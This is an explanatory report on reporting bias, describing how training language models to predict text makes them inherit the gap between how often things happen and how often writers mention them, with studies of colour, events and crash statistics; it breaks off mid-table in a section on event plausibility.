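# How learning from text distorts a language model's picture of the world

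## What does a language model learn when it learns from text?

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a passage and outputs a probability for each word that might come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on large models of this kind. Developers build one from a neural network, which is in effect a long formula with billions of adjustable numbers. They tune those numbers until the network predicts well across an enormous body of writing.

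Learning to predict the next word teaches a model about the world because good predictions often require knowledge. A model that has stored the name of the French capital can better predict the word after "The capital of France is". But text is a skewed record of the world, because people often leave out what their readers already know and don't mention things in proportion to how often they happen.

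A model that learns from this record can inherit its gaps. When it gives a wrong answer, it may lack the knowledge, it may have the knowledge but fail to apply it, or later training may have rewarded the wrong behaviour. These causes can produce the same answer but need different remedies, so it helps to know exactly what the training does.

### Predicting the next word

Developers first cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training then repeats one small exercise. The model receives the opening of a passage and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program looks up how much probability went to the token that the writer in fact used, and nudges the model's numbers so that this token would have received slightly more. The nudges serve to reduce a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. In the notation of Izzo (2026), in *Tracing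 LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, lightly simplified, it reads:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[-\log p_\theta(x_{k+1} \mid x_{1:k})\right]$$

- $D$ is the training text, and $x$ is a passage from it.
- $x_{1:k}$ stands for the first $k$ tokens of the passage, the context, and $x_{k+1}$ for the token that actually follows.
- $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the model.
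- $p_\theta(x_{k+1} \mid x_{1:k})$ is the probability that the model gives to that next token, given the context.
- $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over passages from the text.

The loss is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If the model gave a token probability 1, that token adds nothing to the loss. A token given probability one half adds 0.69 nats, and one given 1 in 100 adds 4.6, so the loss rises sharply when the model gives a very low probability to the token that appears.

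Which model has the lowest possible loss? If the network could represent any pattern at all, Izzo notes, there would be an exact answer:

$$p(x_{k+1} \mid x_{1:k}) = \frac{\text{count}(x_{1:k+1}, D)}{\text{count}(x_{1:k}, D)}$$

The best predictor of the training text is a table of the text's own frequencies. In this table, a token's probability in a given context is the number of times the token follows that context in the text, divided by the number of times the context occurs.

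*Know When You're Wrong* (2026), a paper on detecting model errors, makes the same point by writing the loss as a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the model. The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the text, and it is zero only when the two match. The constant is the unpredictability of the text itself, which training cannot remove. Both formulas involve only sentences about sheep, capitals and weather, not the things themselves.

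### The black sheep

Suppose a body of text contains 100 sentences that give the colour of a sheep, all with the same opening words. Of these, 70 continue with "black" and 30 with "white". Suppose also that 5% of real sheep are black and the rest are white.

A predictor that gives "black" a probability of 0.70 has a loss of 0.36 nats on each of the 70 sentences about black sheep and 1.20 on each of the other 30, an average of about 0.61. A predictor that uses the true proportions, 5% black and 95% white, has almost no loss on the 30 sentences about white sheep but a loss of 3.00 nats on each of the other 70, an average of about 2.11. The last column of the table gives the loss each predictor would have on 100 real sheep.

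| Predictor (invented figures) | Probability of "black" | Loss on the 100 sentences | Loss on 100 real sheep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the text | 0.70 | 0.61 | 1.16 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Matches the world | 0.05 | 2.11 | 0.20 |

The accurate predictor does worst on the sentences, much worse than a coin toss. The order reverses on the animals, but pretraining on text never computes those scores. If a model began with the true proportions, training would raise its probability for "black" until it reached 0.70. More text of the same kind would not help, because a larger sample would only make the estimate of 70% more precise.

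The sheep example comes from Meg Mitchell, a computer scientist who raised it in discussions at a summer research programme at Johns Hopkins University in 2011. Benjamin Van Durme had already described the problem in his 2010 dissertation, calling it "reporting bias", the gap between how often something occurs in the world and how often text mentions it. In English, the idiom "black sheep", meaning the disreputable member of a family, adds to the gap. But the gap would exist even without the idiom, because writers have little reason to mention that a sheep is white. Researchers have since measured such gaps for many other properties and events.

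The loss applies to each context separately, and the same text may well contain the sentence "Most sheep are white". A model that matched its text everywhere would then say "black" after one opening and "white" after another, so it is a little misleading to say that it believes sheep are black. It has learned what people write in each setting, and the answer a user gets depends on which setting the question resembles. The arithmetic shows that when text and world disagree, pretraining does not pull a model towards the world, but it would take an experiment to find out whether an actual model gets the colour of sheep wrong.

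### How closely real models match their text

Real networks cannot store a full table of frequencies, and they have to respond to contexts that never occurred in training. Izzo therefore tested how closely the predictions of the Pythia models match the counts in their training text, which is public. These models have between 70 million and 12 billion adjustable numbers.

He sampled from bins of strings grouped by length and number of occurrences, because most long strings occur only once and a plain random sample would have been nearly useless. For 20% of this sample, the model matched the text almost perfectly, with a distance of at most 0.0056 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Agreement generally rose with model size and the amount of training.

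The remaining 80% is harder to summarise. Many of the worst mismatches involve strings that occur only once or twice. Their counts are a poor guide because a writer might have chosen many other continuations, so the models sensibly spread their probability. Izzo did not expect the other group, which consists of strings that occur 10,000 times or more and can continue in many ways. One is a fragment of program code that declares a text variable, after which almost any name may follow. The 12-billion model matched it badly even though it occurs over 14,000 times. Among such frequent strings, the more open the continuation, the worse the fit (a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Longer contexts improved the fit.

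These models are far smaller than today's leading ones, and a fault at the start of training in the two largest makes comparisons by size less reliable. Still, the result supports the formula as a description of what pretraining produces on average, and it shows how far a single prediction can be from that average. Some of these differences could be useful. For example, a model that generalises across contexts might work out the colour of sheep from sentences about wool, even if its direct evidence suggests a different colour, though the loss doesn't guarantee that it will.

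### Calibrated to what?

Matching frequencies has one clear benefit, calibration, which means that a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this to a weather forecaster, where it should rain on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain.

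Kalai and colleagues also explain why the cross-entropy loss encourages calibration. If a model puts too much probability on the outputs it favours, scaling those probabilities down would lower the loss, so training should make that change if the network is flexible enough. Their argument covers only a weak form of calibration, measured at a single threshold, but it is consistent with OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which they reprint. The plots show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after the first stage of training.

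According to *Know When You're Wrong*, good calibration depends on training data that represent the task the model will face. The predictor that gives "black" with 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated on the invented sentences, where "black" follows exactly 70% of the time, but it would be wrong about most sheep in a field. Good calibration on text is therefore no evidence that the text was a fair sample of the world.

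### From base model to assistant

Everything so far concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of a large body of text. The resulting base model is awkward to use as an assistant. It may follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in text.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, on human judgements about which of two answers is better, and on tasks that a program or another model can score. Much of this is reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The model is no longer being trained to match the frequency of words in a corpus, so the arithmetic in the sheep example does not carry over directly. A grader who marks "black" as wrong could push the model back towards the truth. Kalai and colleagues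 report that post-training reduces some errors that base models copy from their sources, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

Later training can also introduce faults. The GPT-4 plots show worse calibration after reinforcement learning than before, and Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models rewards a guess over an honest "I don't know". An error in a finished assistant may therefore come from the text, the grading, or both.

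Many current models also have a reasoning mode, a setting in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists one called Deep Think as an optional setting for complex problems. Kalai and colleagues give a small example of how these steps can help. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons first, spelled the word out letter by letter and gave the correct answer, 1.

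### What "text-only" means in 2026

One response to the black sheep problem is to show the model images of sheep. Researchers call this grounding, which means connecting words to the things they refer to through perception, action or measurement. The linguist Emily Bender (2019), who also credits the black sheep example to Mitchell, warned that work on learning common sense from text confuses what people say about the world with what is true about it. A model trained only on text has no independent way to tell the two apart.

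Few leading models are still in that position. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and those summaries give a rough picture of what the models were trained on.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, gives the same size ranges for text and images but lists no audio or video. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists text, images, audio and video for the Gemini 3 Pro family. The Anthropic and Google summaries also include data from scored tasks and human judgements. Anthropic lists prompts and preference data from reinforcement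 learning, and Google lists reinforcement-learning data and human preferences.

Strictly speaking, then, none of these models is text-only. The term fits older models, some smaller ones, and experiments that leave out images on purpose. Text still matters, though. OpenAI describes the corpus for Astra as one for a model that outputs text, and says that audio and video enter it partly as transcripts, captions or metadata. Captions are text too, and someone captioning a photograph of a white sheep has no more reason than a novelist to mention its colour. Part of the corpus is also synthetic, meaning that earlier models generated it. Those models had themselves learned from text and could have passed on any skew they picked up.

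It is impossible to work out from these summaries how much weight each kind of data carries. The top bracket for text starts at 10 trillion tokens and has no upper limit, and no figure puts text and images on a common scale. The summaries serve another purpose, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* presents largely as helping copyright holders. *GPAI Training Transparency*, from the Dublin research group AIAL, examined 80 of them and reported vague and incomplete information. The summaries do establish that leading models learn from more than text, but not whether the other data is enough to correct the distortions that text introduces.

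Three skews in the text matter most for the rest of this report. First, writers leave out obvious facts that readers can supply, such as that a visitor in a novel is breathing. Second, people who don't know something, such as the date of a battle, seldom write that they don't know it, so the corpus mostly contains answers from people who knew or thought they did. Third, writers repeat famous questions with their answers so often that the first few words of a riddle are enough to predict the usual answer, even when someone has changed the riddle.

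## Why does text mention rare things more often than common ones?

Before large language models existed, researchers who were extracting facts from text to build databases of common sense noticed how much writers leave out. Much of their work assumed that claims that appeared more often were more likely to be true or typical. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) checked this assumption by counting mentions in text.

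They used Google's Web 1T collection, which lists short sequences of words and how often each occurs in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. They also used Knext, a program that parses sentences and turns them into general claims. In an example from Rudinger's (2017) lecture slides, Knext derives the claim that a person may have hands from a sentence saying that a man put his hands in his pockets. It had collected 73 million distinct claims from sources that included news, novels, Wikipedia and blogs.

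Counting sometimes gives the right answer. Knext learned 327 times that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and only 126 times that the Sun may revolve around the Earth. The counts were much less reliable for ordinary facts about people.

| Word or phrase | Count in web text | Times Knext learned the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Eye(s), after "his", "her", "my" or "your" | 18,455,030 | 934,721 |
| Spleen, after the same words | 47,216 | 1,568 |
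| Murdered | 2,843,529 | 16,890 |
| Breathed | 725,034 | 41,215 |
| Was late | 368,922 | 31,168 |
| Was on time | 23,997 | 14 |

Eyes come up in text about 390 times as often as spleens, although nearly everybody has both. "Was late" is 15 times as common as "was on time". Most races have at least as many losers as winners, but "won the race" occurs 66,011 times and "lost the race" only 10,430. Embarrassment about losing can't be the whole explanation, because neutral phrases such as "entered the race" and "ran in the race" occur only 22,512 times in total. Even for the Academy Awards, where every winner was first a nominee, "won" is more than three times as common as "nominated for".

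Later papers often repeat the comparison of murder with breathing, but it is less reliable than it looks. The order is reversed in the Knext column, partly because Knext discards claims about murder that don't mention a victim. The verbs are also all in the past tense, which is a more natural way to report a murder than to report breathing. Even so, "inhaled", "exhaled" and "breathed" together appear only 1.9 million times, well below the count for "murdered". The exact ratios depend on the choice of words, but people breathe so much more often than they murder that no choice of words could make these counts reflect how often each happens.

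### Mentions per crash

How far text departs from the world depends on two things, how often something happens and how readily people write about it. A simple selection model separates them:

$$s_i = \frac{f_i \, r_i}{\sum_j f_j \, r_j}$$

- $s_i$ is the share of mentions that go to events of type $i$.
- $f_i$ is the number of times such events happen in the world.
- $r_i$ is the reporting rate, the average number of mentions in text per occurrence in the world.
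- The sum runs over all the types of event under comparison.

Gordon and Van Durme don't write their argument as a formula. This formula is true by definition, because the reporting rate is mentions divided by occurrences, but it is still useful. It shows that text is a fair sample, with the same share of each type of event as the world, only if every type has the same reporting rate. In the invented sheep example, the reporting rate for black sheep was about 44 times the rate for white ones.

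Calculating a reporting rate requires a count from the world and a count from text. For crashes, Gordon and Van Durme compared official figures for travel in the United States in 2006 with the number of times that phrases such as "car crash" and "car accident" occur in the web text. The last column below is a further calculation from their figures that they did not make themselves.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions | Mentions per crash |
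|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,300 |

By this calculation, people report a plane crash about 18,000 times as readily as a car crash. Car crashes still get more mentions in total, because they are about 52,000 times as common. But plane crashes get more mentions than motorcycle crashes, because motorcycles crash only about 1,200 times as often as planes, while the reporting rate for planes is about 2,700 times as high. A rare event gets more mentions than a common one only when the ratio of their reporting rates is larger than the ratio of their frequencies. If the rare event's reporting advantage is smaller than that, the common event still gets more mentions, but the gap is narrower in text than in reality.

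These rates are rough because the two counts cover different events. The official count is for one country in one year, while a web page might mention a crash from any country or decade, or from a film. One disaster can produce thousands of mentions. People also describe car crashes in words that the search would have missed, such as "he hit a tree". Some of this probably inflates the rate for planes, though older and foreign car crashes are on the web too. To explain the whole gap, these mismatches would have to inflate the rate for planes relative to the rate for cars by a factor of 18,000.

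The same calculation can be done for murder and breathing, using figures that Shwartz and Choi collected to test language models in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (2020). They estimate that an American takes about 660 million breaths in a lifetime and that murder accounts for one death in 229. They also counted mentions of 20 actions in Google's word sequences, using patterns such as "person is breathing". Being murdered made up 3.0% of the mentions they counted, and breathing 0.35%.

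That count of murders includes the word "killed", which also describes accidents. Subtracting the separate figure for "killed" leaves about 0.4%, so murder is only slightly ahead. Even then, the reporting rate for being murdered is more than 100 billion times the rate for a breath. That ratio depends as much on the unit as on writers, because nobody thinks of each breath as an event. Counting a lifetime of breathing as a single fact about a person would reduce the ratio to a few hundred. Crashes are a better case for the model because people agree on what one crash is.

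### Why writers leave out the ordinary

The usual explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he proposed that people in conversation follow cooperative rules, or maxims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* divides the maxim of quantity into two rules, to be as informative as the exchange requires and to be no more informative than that. Rudinger illustrates the second with someone who breaks it by answering "What are you doing?" with "Breathing, and occasionally blinking".

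Grice had doubts about the second injunction, since a speaker who gives too much information may only be wasting time. But he also saw that hearers might look for a point in the extra detail and be misled, and this reason matters more for reporting bias. A reader who sees "the man with two legs" will wonder why the writer mentioned the legs. Leaving out the obvious therefore saves effort and prevents a wrong inference.

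Gordon and Van Durme's first hypothesis, which follows from the maxim, is that the more people expect something, the less likely they are to make it the main point of a sentence. Writers are more likely to mention a pencil's color if it is blue than if it is yellow. They also leave out consequences that are certain, so nobody writes "I paid for the book and then I owned it". But "I crashed my car. It was totalled" is natural, because a crash does not always destroy the car.

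Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, later tested a version of this idea. They asked crowdworkers which colours 521 common objects come in, then counted how often writers put a colour word directly before each object's name. If writers leave out what readers already know, they should name the colour of a carrot less often than the colour of a shirt. In Google's collection of word sequences from books, they did:

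- Objects with one typical colour, such as carrots and spinach, had a colour word in 5.6% of mentions.
- Objects with a few typical colours, such as apples, had one in 9.7%.
- Objects that come in any colour, such as shirts and cars, had one in 20.3%.

The order was the same in Wikipedia, with smaller differences. When writers name the colour of a one-colour object, they are often describing an unusual one. "Green banana" is more than four times as common in the books as "yellow banana". The most frequent colour word matched the crowdworkers' top choice for only 44% of the one-colour objects. The method misses sentences such as "the banana was yellow", but it supports the idea that the more predictable a fact is, the less often writers state it.

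### Interest, genre and what children already know

Gordon and Van Durme suggest that plane crashes get so much attention because people want to be interesting as well as informative. They regard the wish to be interesting as a psychological or social matter more than a rule of language. Their second hypothesis is that people report what they value even when it is unsurprising. A report on a forest fire will give the number of homes destroyed but probably not the number of chipmunks killed. Hair colour shows both effects. "Brown hair" appears more often in the web text than "red hair" (594,997 times to 382,989), but red hair is far rarer in the population than those counts suggest.

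The third hypothesis is, conversely, that people leave out even unusual facts if they are trivial. A scratch on someone's left bicep may be less common than a pregnancy, but hardly anyone would write about it. Writers therefore favour what is worth telling, which depends only partly on how rare it is.

News is an extreme case. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared deaths from 15 causes in the United States in 2023 with the share of articles in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News that mentioned each cause. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths and received 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism received more than half. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people that year, the ratio was more than 18,000. This ratio is not strictly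 a reporting rate, because an article can mention terrorism without reporting any of those 16 deaths.

Our World in Data attributes the pattern partly to the news's need for novelty. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so a headline about it would be the same tomorrow. A murder has a named victim and a story that readers are more likely to click on. The three outlets it studied have different politics but made very similar choices, so the cause probably has more to do with how news works in general than with any one newsroom.

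The fourth hypothesis is that reporting rates depend on genre. An encyclopedia, a novel and a sports page each have their own rates, and a corpus that mixes them has an average of those rates. Changing the mix changes the counts even if nothing in the world has changed. This kind of selection can also distort a database built by hand, such as Cyc, a collection of common-sense knowledge. Cyc once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous because, according to its founder, Douglas Lenat, the only people from earlier times in it were famous ones.

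The fifth hypothesis concerns knowledge that people almost never state because they are born with it or learn it before they can speak. By handling objects, infants learn that a solid thing keeps its shape and that they can't grab something out of reach. Gordon and Van Durme add facts implied by the meanings of words, such as the fact that walking involves moving one's legs. The reporting rate for such facts is close to zero, so even a very large corpus may contain few mentions of them.

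This selection can also affect human readers. *Hey, guess what* (2026), a paper on how people infer what is typical, discusses a listener who hears that Anahita was in tears while thanking her boss. The listener may conclude that crying is more typical of Anahita than of other people. In a survey that Our World in Data cites, 33% of Americans who often followed local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their family, against 10% of those who rarely did. Worried people may seek out such news, so the survey does not show which came first.

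### The same omissions in training data

The web text that Gordon and Van Durme used is now twenty years old. More recently, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, examined captions in data for training models that handle both images and text. Captions have an advantage over the crash figures because the photograph records what the writer could have mentioned. Almost any photograph of two objects shows where one is relative to the other.

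Kamath and colleagues searched LAION-2B, a collection of captioned web images, for words about position, number, negation and time. They then checked samples of 100 by hand, because a search for "right of" also finds "right of way". They estimate that only 0.1% of captions describe a spatial relation that the image shows, 0.1% contain negation, 0.2% describe relations in time and 1.7% give counts of objects. The word "black" alone occurs in 3.2% of captions.

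Grice's maxims explain why people leave out spatial relations, exact counts, absences and obvious consequences. "A cat left of a dog" gives one animal undue importance and leaves it unclear whose left the writer means, so people write "a cat and a dog". People tend not to specify that there were six cats, because counting takes effort and few readers care about the exact number. Nobody says that a picture contains no parrots unless they have a special reason to. A caption for a boy throwing a ball is unlikely to add that the ball will fall, because this is obvious.

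Captions depend on the instructions their writers receive. When people described the same images under two newer sets of instructions, they mentioned counts and spatial relations two to three times as often as people had under the older instructions for COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs. The COCO writers could evidently see these things but had no reason to mention them.

Captions written by models have the same problem. The training set of LLaVA-1.5, an image-and-text model, includes captions generated by language models. Its rate of spatial relations is 4.7%, higher than LAION-2B's, but its rate of relations in time is still only 0.6%.

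Researchers have also tried to collect obvious facts on purpose. Kamath and colleagues credit large commonsense datasets with supplying what ordinary text leaves out. ATOMIC, one of the best known, consists of if-then statements about everyday events. Yet *Hey, guess what* reports that highly atypical events, such as one person murdering another, are quite common in ATOMIC. Such a dataset can teach a model what follows from a murder, but its events may not occur in realistic proportions.

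### How ordinary facts leave traces

Nobody could work out how often things happen just from their shares of the mentions in text. If no reporting rate is zero, any set of frequencies could produce any set of shares, given the right reporting rates. But text also contains other evidence, because writers rely on ordinary facts even when they don't state them. Gordon and Van Durme list several constructions that reveal those facts.

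| Sentence | What it reveals | Construction |
|---|---|---|
| "Both my legs hurt." | A person normally has two legs. | Presupposition |
| "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break." | A dropped glass often breaks. | Disconfirmed expectation |
| "I hadn't slept in days." | People normally sleep at least once a day. | Disconfirmed expectation |
| "The tree had no branches." | Trees usually have branches. | Implicit denial |

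A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted and expects the listener to accept. "Both my legs" makes sense only if the speaker has exactly two. In the sentence about the glass, the word "but" marks a contrast with what the listener would have expected. The maxim of quantity explains the sentence about the tree, since a speaker would have little reason to mention missing branches if most trees had no branches. Because people tend not to state ordinary facts directly, the exceptions they mention are informative about what is normal.

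Some researchers built methods on these patterns. *Using Textual Patterns to Learn Expected Event Frequencies* (Gordon and Schubert, 2012) uses simple phrases to learn how often people do ordinary things such as sleep or eat a sandwich. A group at Oregon State University used knowledge of how writers select facts to draw inferences from what they omit. If a text says that someone is a Canadian citizen but gives no birthplace, the person was probably born in Canada, because a writer would be likely to mention a foreign birthplace, as in "Egyptian-born Canadian".

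General rules help too. A later version of Knext applied the rule that if some members of a class have a body part, nearly all do. The spleen's low count no longer mattered, because the system only needed to learn from text that a spleen is a body part, and one clear sentence might be enough for that.

Skewed word counts are therefore weaker evidence of missing knowledge. A corpus can contain "murdered" more often than "breathed" and still include thousands of sentences about people holding their breath or gasping for air, which make little sense unless people normally breathe. A language model can in principle learn what such sentences take for granted, because that knowledge helps it predict text. For example, knowing that dropped glasses tend to break helps it predict what follows "I dropped the glass, but".

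These clues to what is normal have limits, though. Shwartz and Choi note that an earlier attempt to extract rules from disconfirmed expectations had too few suitable sentences to work with. Some clues are also vague. "Molly handed me a blue pencil" suggests that some pencils are not blue, but not that many are yellow. Even passing references can be skewed toward rare events, since writers refer to a "plane that crashed" more often than to a "plane that landed". And a "but" shows that an outcome was expected without showing whether it happens 60% or 95% of the time, so text may reveal what is normal more reliably than how common it is.

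Gordon and Van Durme found no complete solution to reporting bias and thought that, at worst, it might limit what anyone can learn from text. Any such limit must be higher than the raw counts suggest. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) found that very large models trained only on text overcame some of the skew in how text reports the colours of objects. The models could hardly have done this if the distorted counts were the only information in the text.

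## Do language models inherit the skew, and do larger ones correct it?

A model could correct for the skewed counts by learning from indirect clues, such as the "but" in "she dropped the glass, but it didn't break." To test this, researchers compare a model's estimates with both the world and the text. If the estimates match the text where the two differ, the model has inherited the skew. These tests began with small models in 2020, and tests of larger models have since overturned some of the early conclusions.

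### Breathing, dying and murder

Shwartz and Choi collected their figures for breaths and murders to test BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, well-known models of the time. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters. They gave each model unfinished sentences such as "The person is ..." and recorded the probability of each possible verb for the gap. They then turned the scores for 20 actions into shares and compared these with how often each action happens in an American's lifetime.

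The models did better than raw word counts on some common actions that writers seldom mention, such as blinking and eating, but worse on thinking and breathing. They also overestimated the frequency of some rare events, such as dying, even more than the counts did. After "The person is", BERT's most probable verb was "killed", at 7.5%, ahead of "married" and "dying". The overall error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (0 is a perfect match), was 2.94 for the raw counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for BERT and GPT-2. Shwartz and Choi concluded that models amplify the bias in their training text.

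That goes slightly beyond what the test shows. The counts came from Google's web collection, not from the models' training text. Shwartz and Choi themselves suggest that BERT overestimated how often people die because its training text included Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people. If so, BERT may have accurately matched the frequencies in its own training text. "The person is ..." is also an odd prompt for measuring how often people breathe, because someone who starts a sentence that way is usually about to report something notable. A good predictor should therefore give notable events a high probability.

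Shwartz and Choi also tested models' predictions of what happens next. Given "The man turned on the faucet. As a result," the largest GPT-2 described water flowing in the bathtub in one setting and wrote "the man's blood was sprayed everywhere" in another. On a test with two possible causes or effects to choose from, the best model was right 61% of the time, compared with 55% for always choosing the more common answer.

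They then tried to use disconfirmed expectations, the construction in the sentence about the glass. If "yet she did not lose her appetite" sounds natural after a girl finds a bug in her cereal, losing her appetite must be the normal outcome. Adding such sentences usually made the models less accurate. One model, for example, rated it plausible that a cook ran out of onions and yet, for some reason, his eyes did not water. It had learned to associate onions with watering eyes, but the "not" had little effect on its rating. These models could not reliably use the clues in the text.

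The overrating of deaths and murders is the best-known result about inherited skew, but it is also one of the most dated, because published repeats of the action test on current models are hard to find. It is therefore unclear whether scale has corrected it.

### The colour of a banana

Colour makes a cleaner test because people can say what colour things are. Shwartz and Choi tested models on colour, but they took their answers from Wikipedia. They hid the colour words in its sentences and marked a model right if it guessed the hidden word. The most common colour for a banana in those sentences was green, so, as Shwartz and Choi acknowledged, the answer key had the same skew they were studying.

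Paik and colleagues used human judgements instead. Their crowdworkers rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how often each of 521 objects comes in each of 11 basic colours, and the researchers turned the ratings into shares. Orange received about 80% of the total for carrots. For a single object, such as a banana, the test works like this:

1. The crowdworkers' ratings put the 11 colours in order, with yellow at the top.
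2. Word counts from books put them in a different order, with green above yellow.
3. The model receives a sentence such as "Most bananas are ..." and its probabilities for the 11 colour words give another order.
4. A rank correlation measures how closely the model's order agrees with the people's order and with the text's. It is 1 if two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

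With a similar sentence, RoBERTa's top colour for bananas was green.

Paik and colleagues tested 14 text-only versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT. The models' answers had an average correlation of 0.63 with the text but only 0.40 to 0.43 with people, and they agreed with people least on objects that have one typical colour. On those objects, the best version of each model named the right colour between 34% and 43% of the time. Picking the most frequent colour word in books would have been right more often. Paik and colleagues concluded that reporting bias inherently limits what a model can learn from text alone.

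The researchers also tested CLIP, a model trained on images paired with captions. CLIP doesn't predict words, so it can't complete a sentence. They therefore trained a small separate network to predict an object's colours from each model's numerical representation of the object's name. They used up to 311 objects for training and tested the network on others. With all 311, CLIP's correlation with people reached 0.64, against 0.54 for GPT-2 and 0.55 for RoBERTa.

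Images seem to have helped, though CLIP also differs from the other two models in its design and training text. The text-only models also scored well above their earlier results from completing sentences, so they probably contained some information about colour that their answers did not show. Part of the gain may have come from the small network, which could itself learn general facts, such as that few objects are purple.

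### What changed with size

A year later, Liu and colleagues gave the colour test to much larger models, GPT-3 from OpenAI and PaLM from Google. They used the sentence "It is known that most bananas have the color ...", changing only the object. The table gives results from the version of the test in which they put five solved examples about other objects before the sentence. The accuracy column covers only objects with one typical colour, while the correlations cover all 521 objects. The GPT-3 model sizes are outside estimates because OpenAI did not publish them.

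| Source of the answers | Adjustable numbers (billions) | Top colour right | Correlation with people | Correlation with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts from books | – | 44% | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3 | 0.35 | 20% | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 | 32% | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 | 54% | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 82% | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| PaLM | 8 | 53% | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| PaLM | 62 | 73% | 0.62 | 0.61 |
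| PaLM | 540 | 81% | 0.66 | 0.60 |

The smallest GPT-3 model matched neither people nor text very well. Larger GPT-3 models matched both better, but the largest matched text slightly less well than the next largest, even as its agreement with people kept rising. The largest model had also learned from more recent data than the smaller ones, so the PaLM models are better evidence about the effect of size. They show the same trend towards people and slightly away from text.

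The largest PaLM's accuracy of 81% is probably an underestimate. Liu and colleagues examined ten of its errors and found only one clear mistake, a red picnic basket. The others were debatable, such as yellow for mangoes, where the crowdworkers preferred orange, and grey for kangaroos, where they preferred brown. For the typical colours of common objects, scale removed most of the error that Paik and colleagues had thought inherent in text.

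Some of the text's influence remained. Without the five examples, the largest GPT-3 model had a correlation of 0.65 with the text and 0.53 with people, and the largest PaLM had correlations of 0.66 and 0.44. Even with examples, the two models' correlations with the text were too high, at 0.56 and 0.60. A model that matched people exactly would have a correlation of 0.44 with the text, because that is the correlation between the word counts and people.

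On one-colour objects, the largest PaLM was right 53% of the time without examples and 81% with five. The examples were sentences about other objects, so they couldn't teach the model the colour of a banana, but they could make clear that the question was about typical colours. Much of PaLM's error without examples was therefore a failure to apply what it knew, rather than a lack of knowledge.

Small models had trouble with the task itself. Paik and colleagues tried ten sentences for each object and kept the best result. When Liu and colleagues restricted RoBERTa to a single sentence, its accuracy over all 521 objects fell from 38% to 7%, about the same as guessing. A score that low is evidence that RoBERTa did not handle the sentence, not that it had learned the wrong colours from skewed text.

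The larger models may have avoided being misled by the phrase "green banana" by combining evidence from many contexts. Liu and colleagues also raise a less impressive possibility. Someone who writes "green banana" is usually describing one particular banana, whereas someone who writes "most bananas are ..." is making a general claim and will probably say yellow. A large model could learn to tell these settings apart and still be matching its text in each of them, as in the sheep example.

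The wording of the question mattered. Without examples, the largest GPT-3 model chose the typical colour for 56% of objects when the sentence said "most". This fell to 27% with "some", 23% with "few" and 14% with "no". A competent reader would also respond this way, since "few bananas are yellow" would be false. But because the answers depend on the wording, a good score on "most" does not guarantee that the model will use the same knowledge when it writes a story about a fruit bowl.

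Liu and colleagues compared the models with counts from books and Wikipedia rather than from the models' training text, which might describe colours differently. They doubt that this difference could explain 80% accuracy. Colour is also an easy case in that one sentence saying ripe bananas are yellow is enough to settle the answer, whereas nobody writes down how often most things happen.

### Impossible events and unlikely ones

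Events are closer to the original problem of murder and breathing. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, gave models pairs of short sentences and checked which sentence in each pair had the higher probability. In their main set, both sentences used the same words, with the participants swapped:

- **Possible or impossible:** "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher".
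- **Likely or unlikely:** "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny".

The researchers tested five models that had only been pretrained, from BERT to MPT, a 2023 model with 30 billion parameters. A model got a pair of sentences right if it gave the more plausible one a higher probability. The researchers scored people the same way, using average plausibility ratings.

| Accuracy | People | Average of the five models | MPT |
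|---|---|---|---|
| Possible against impossible | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Likely against unlikely | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

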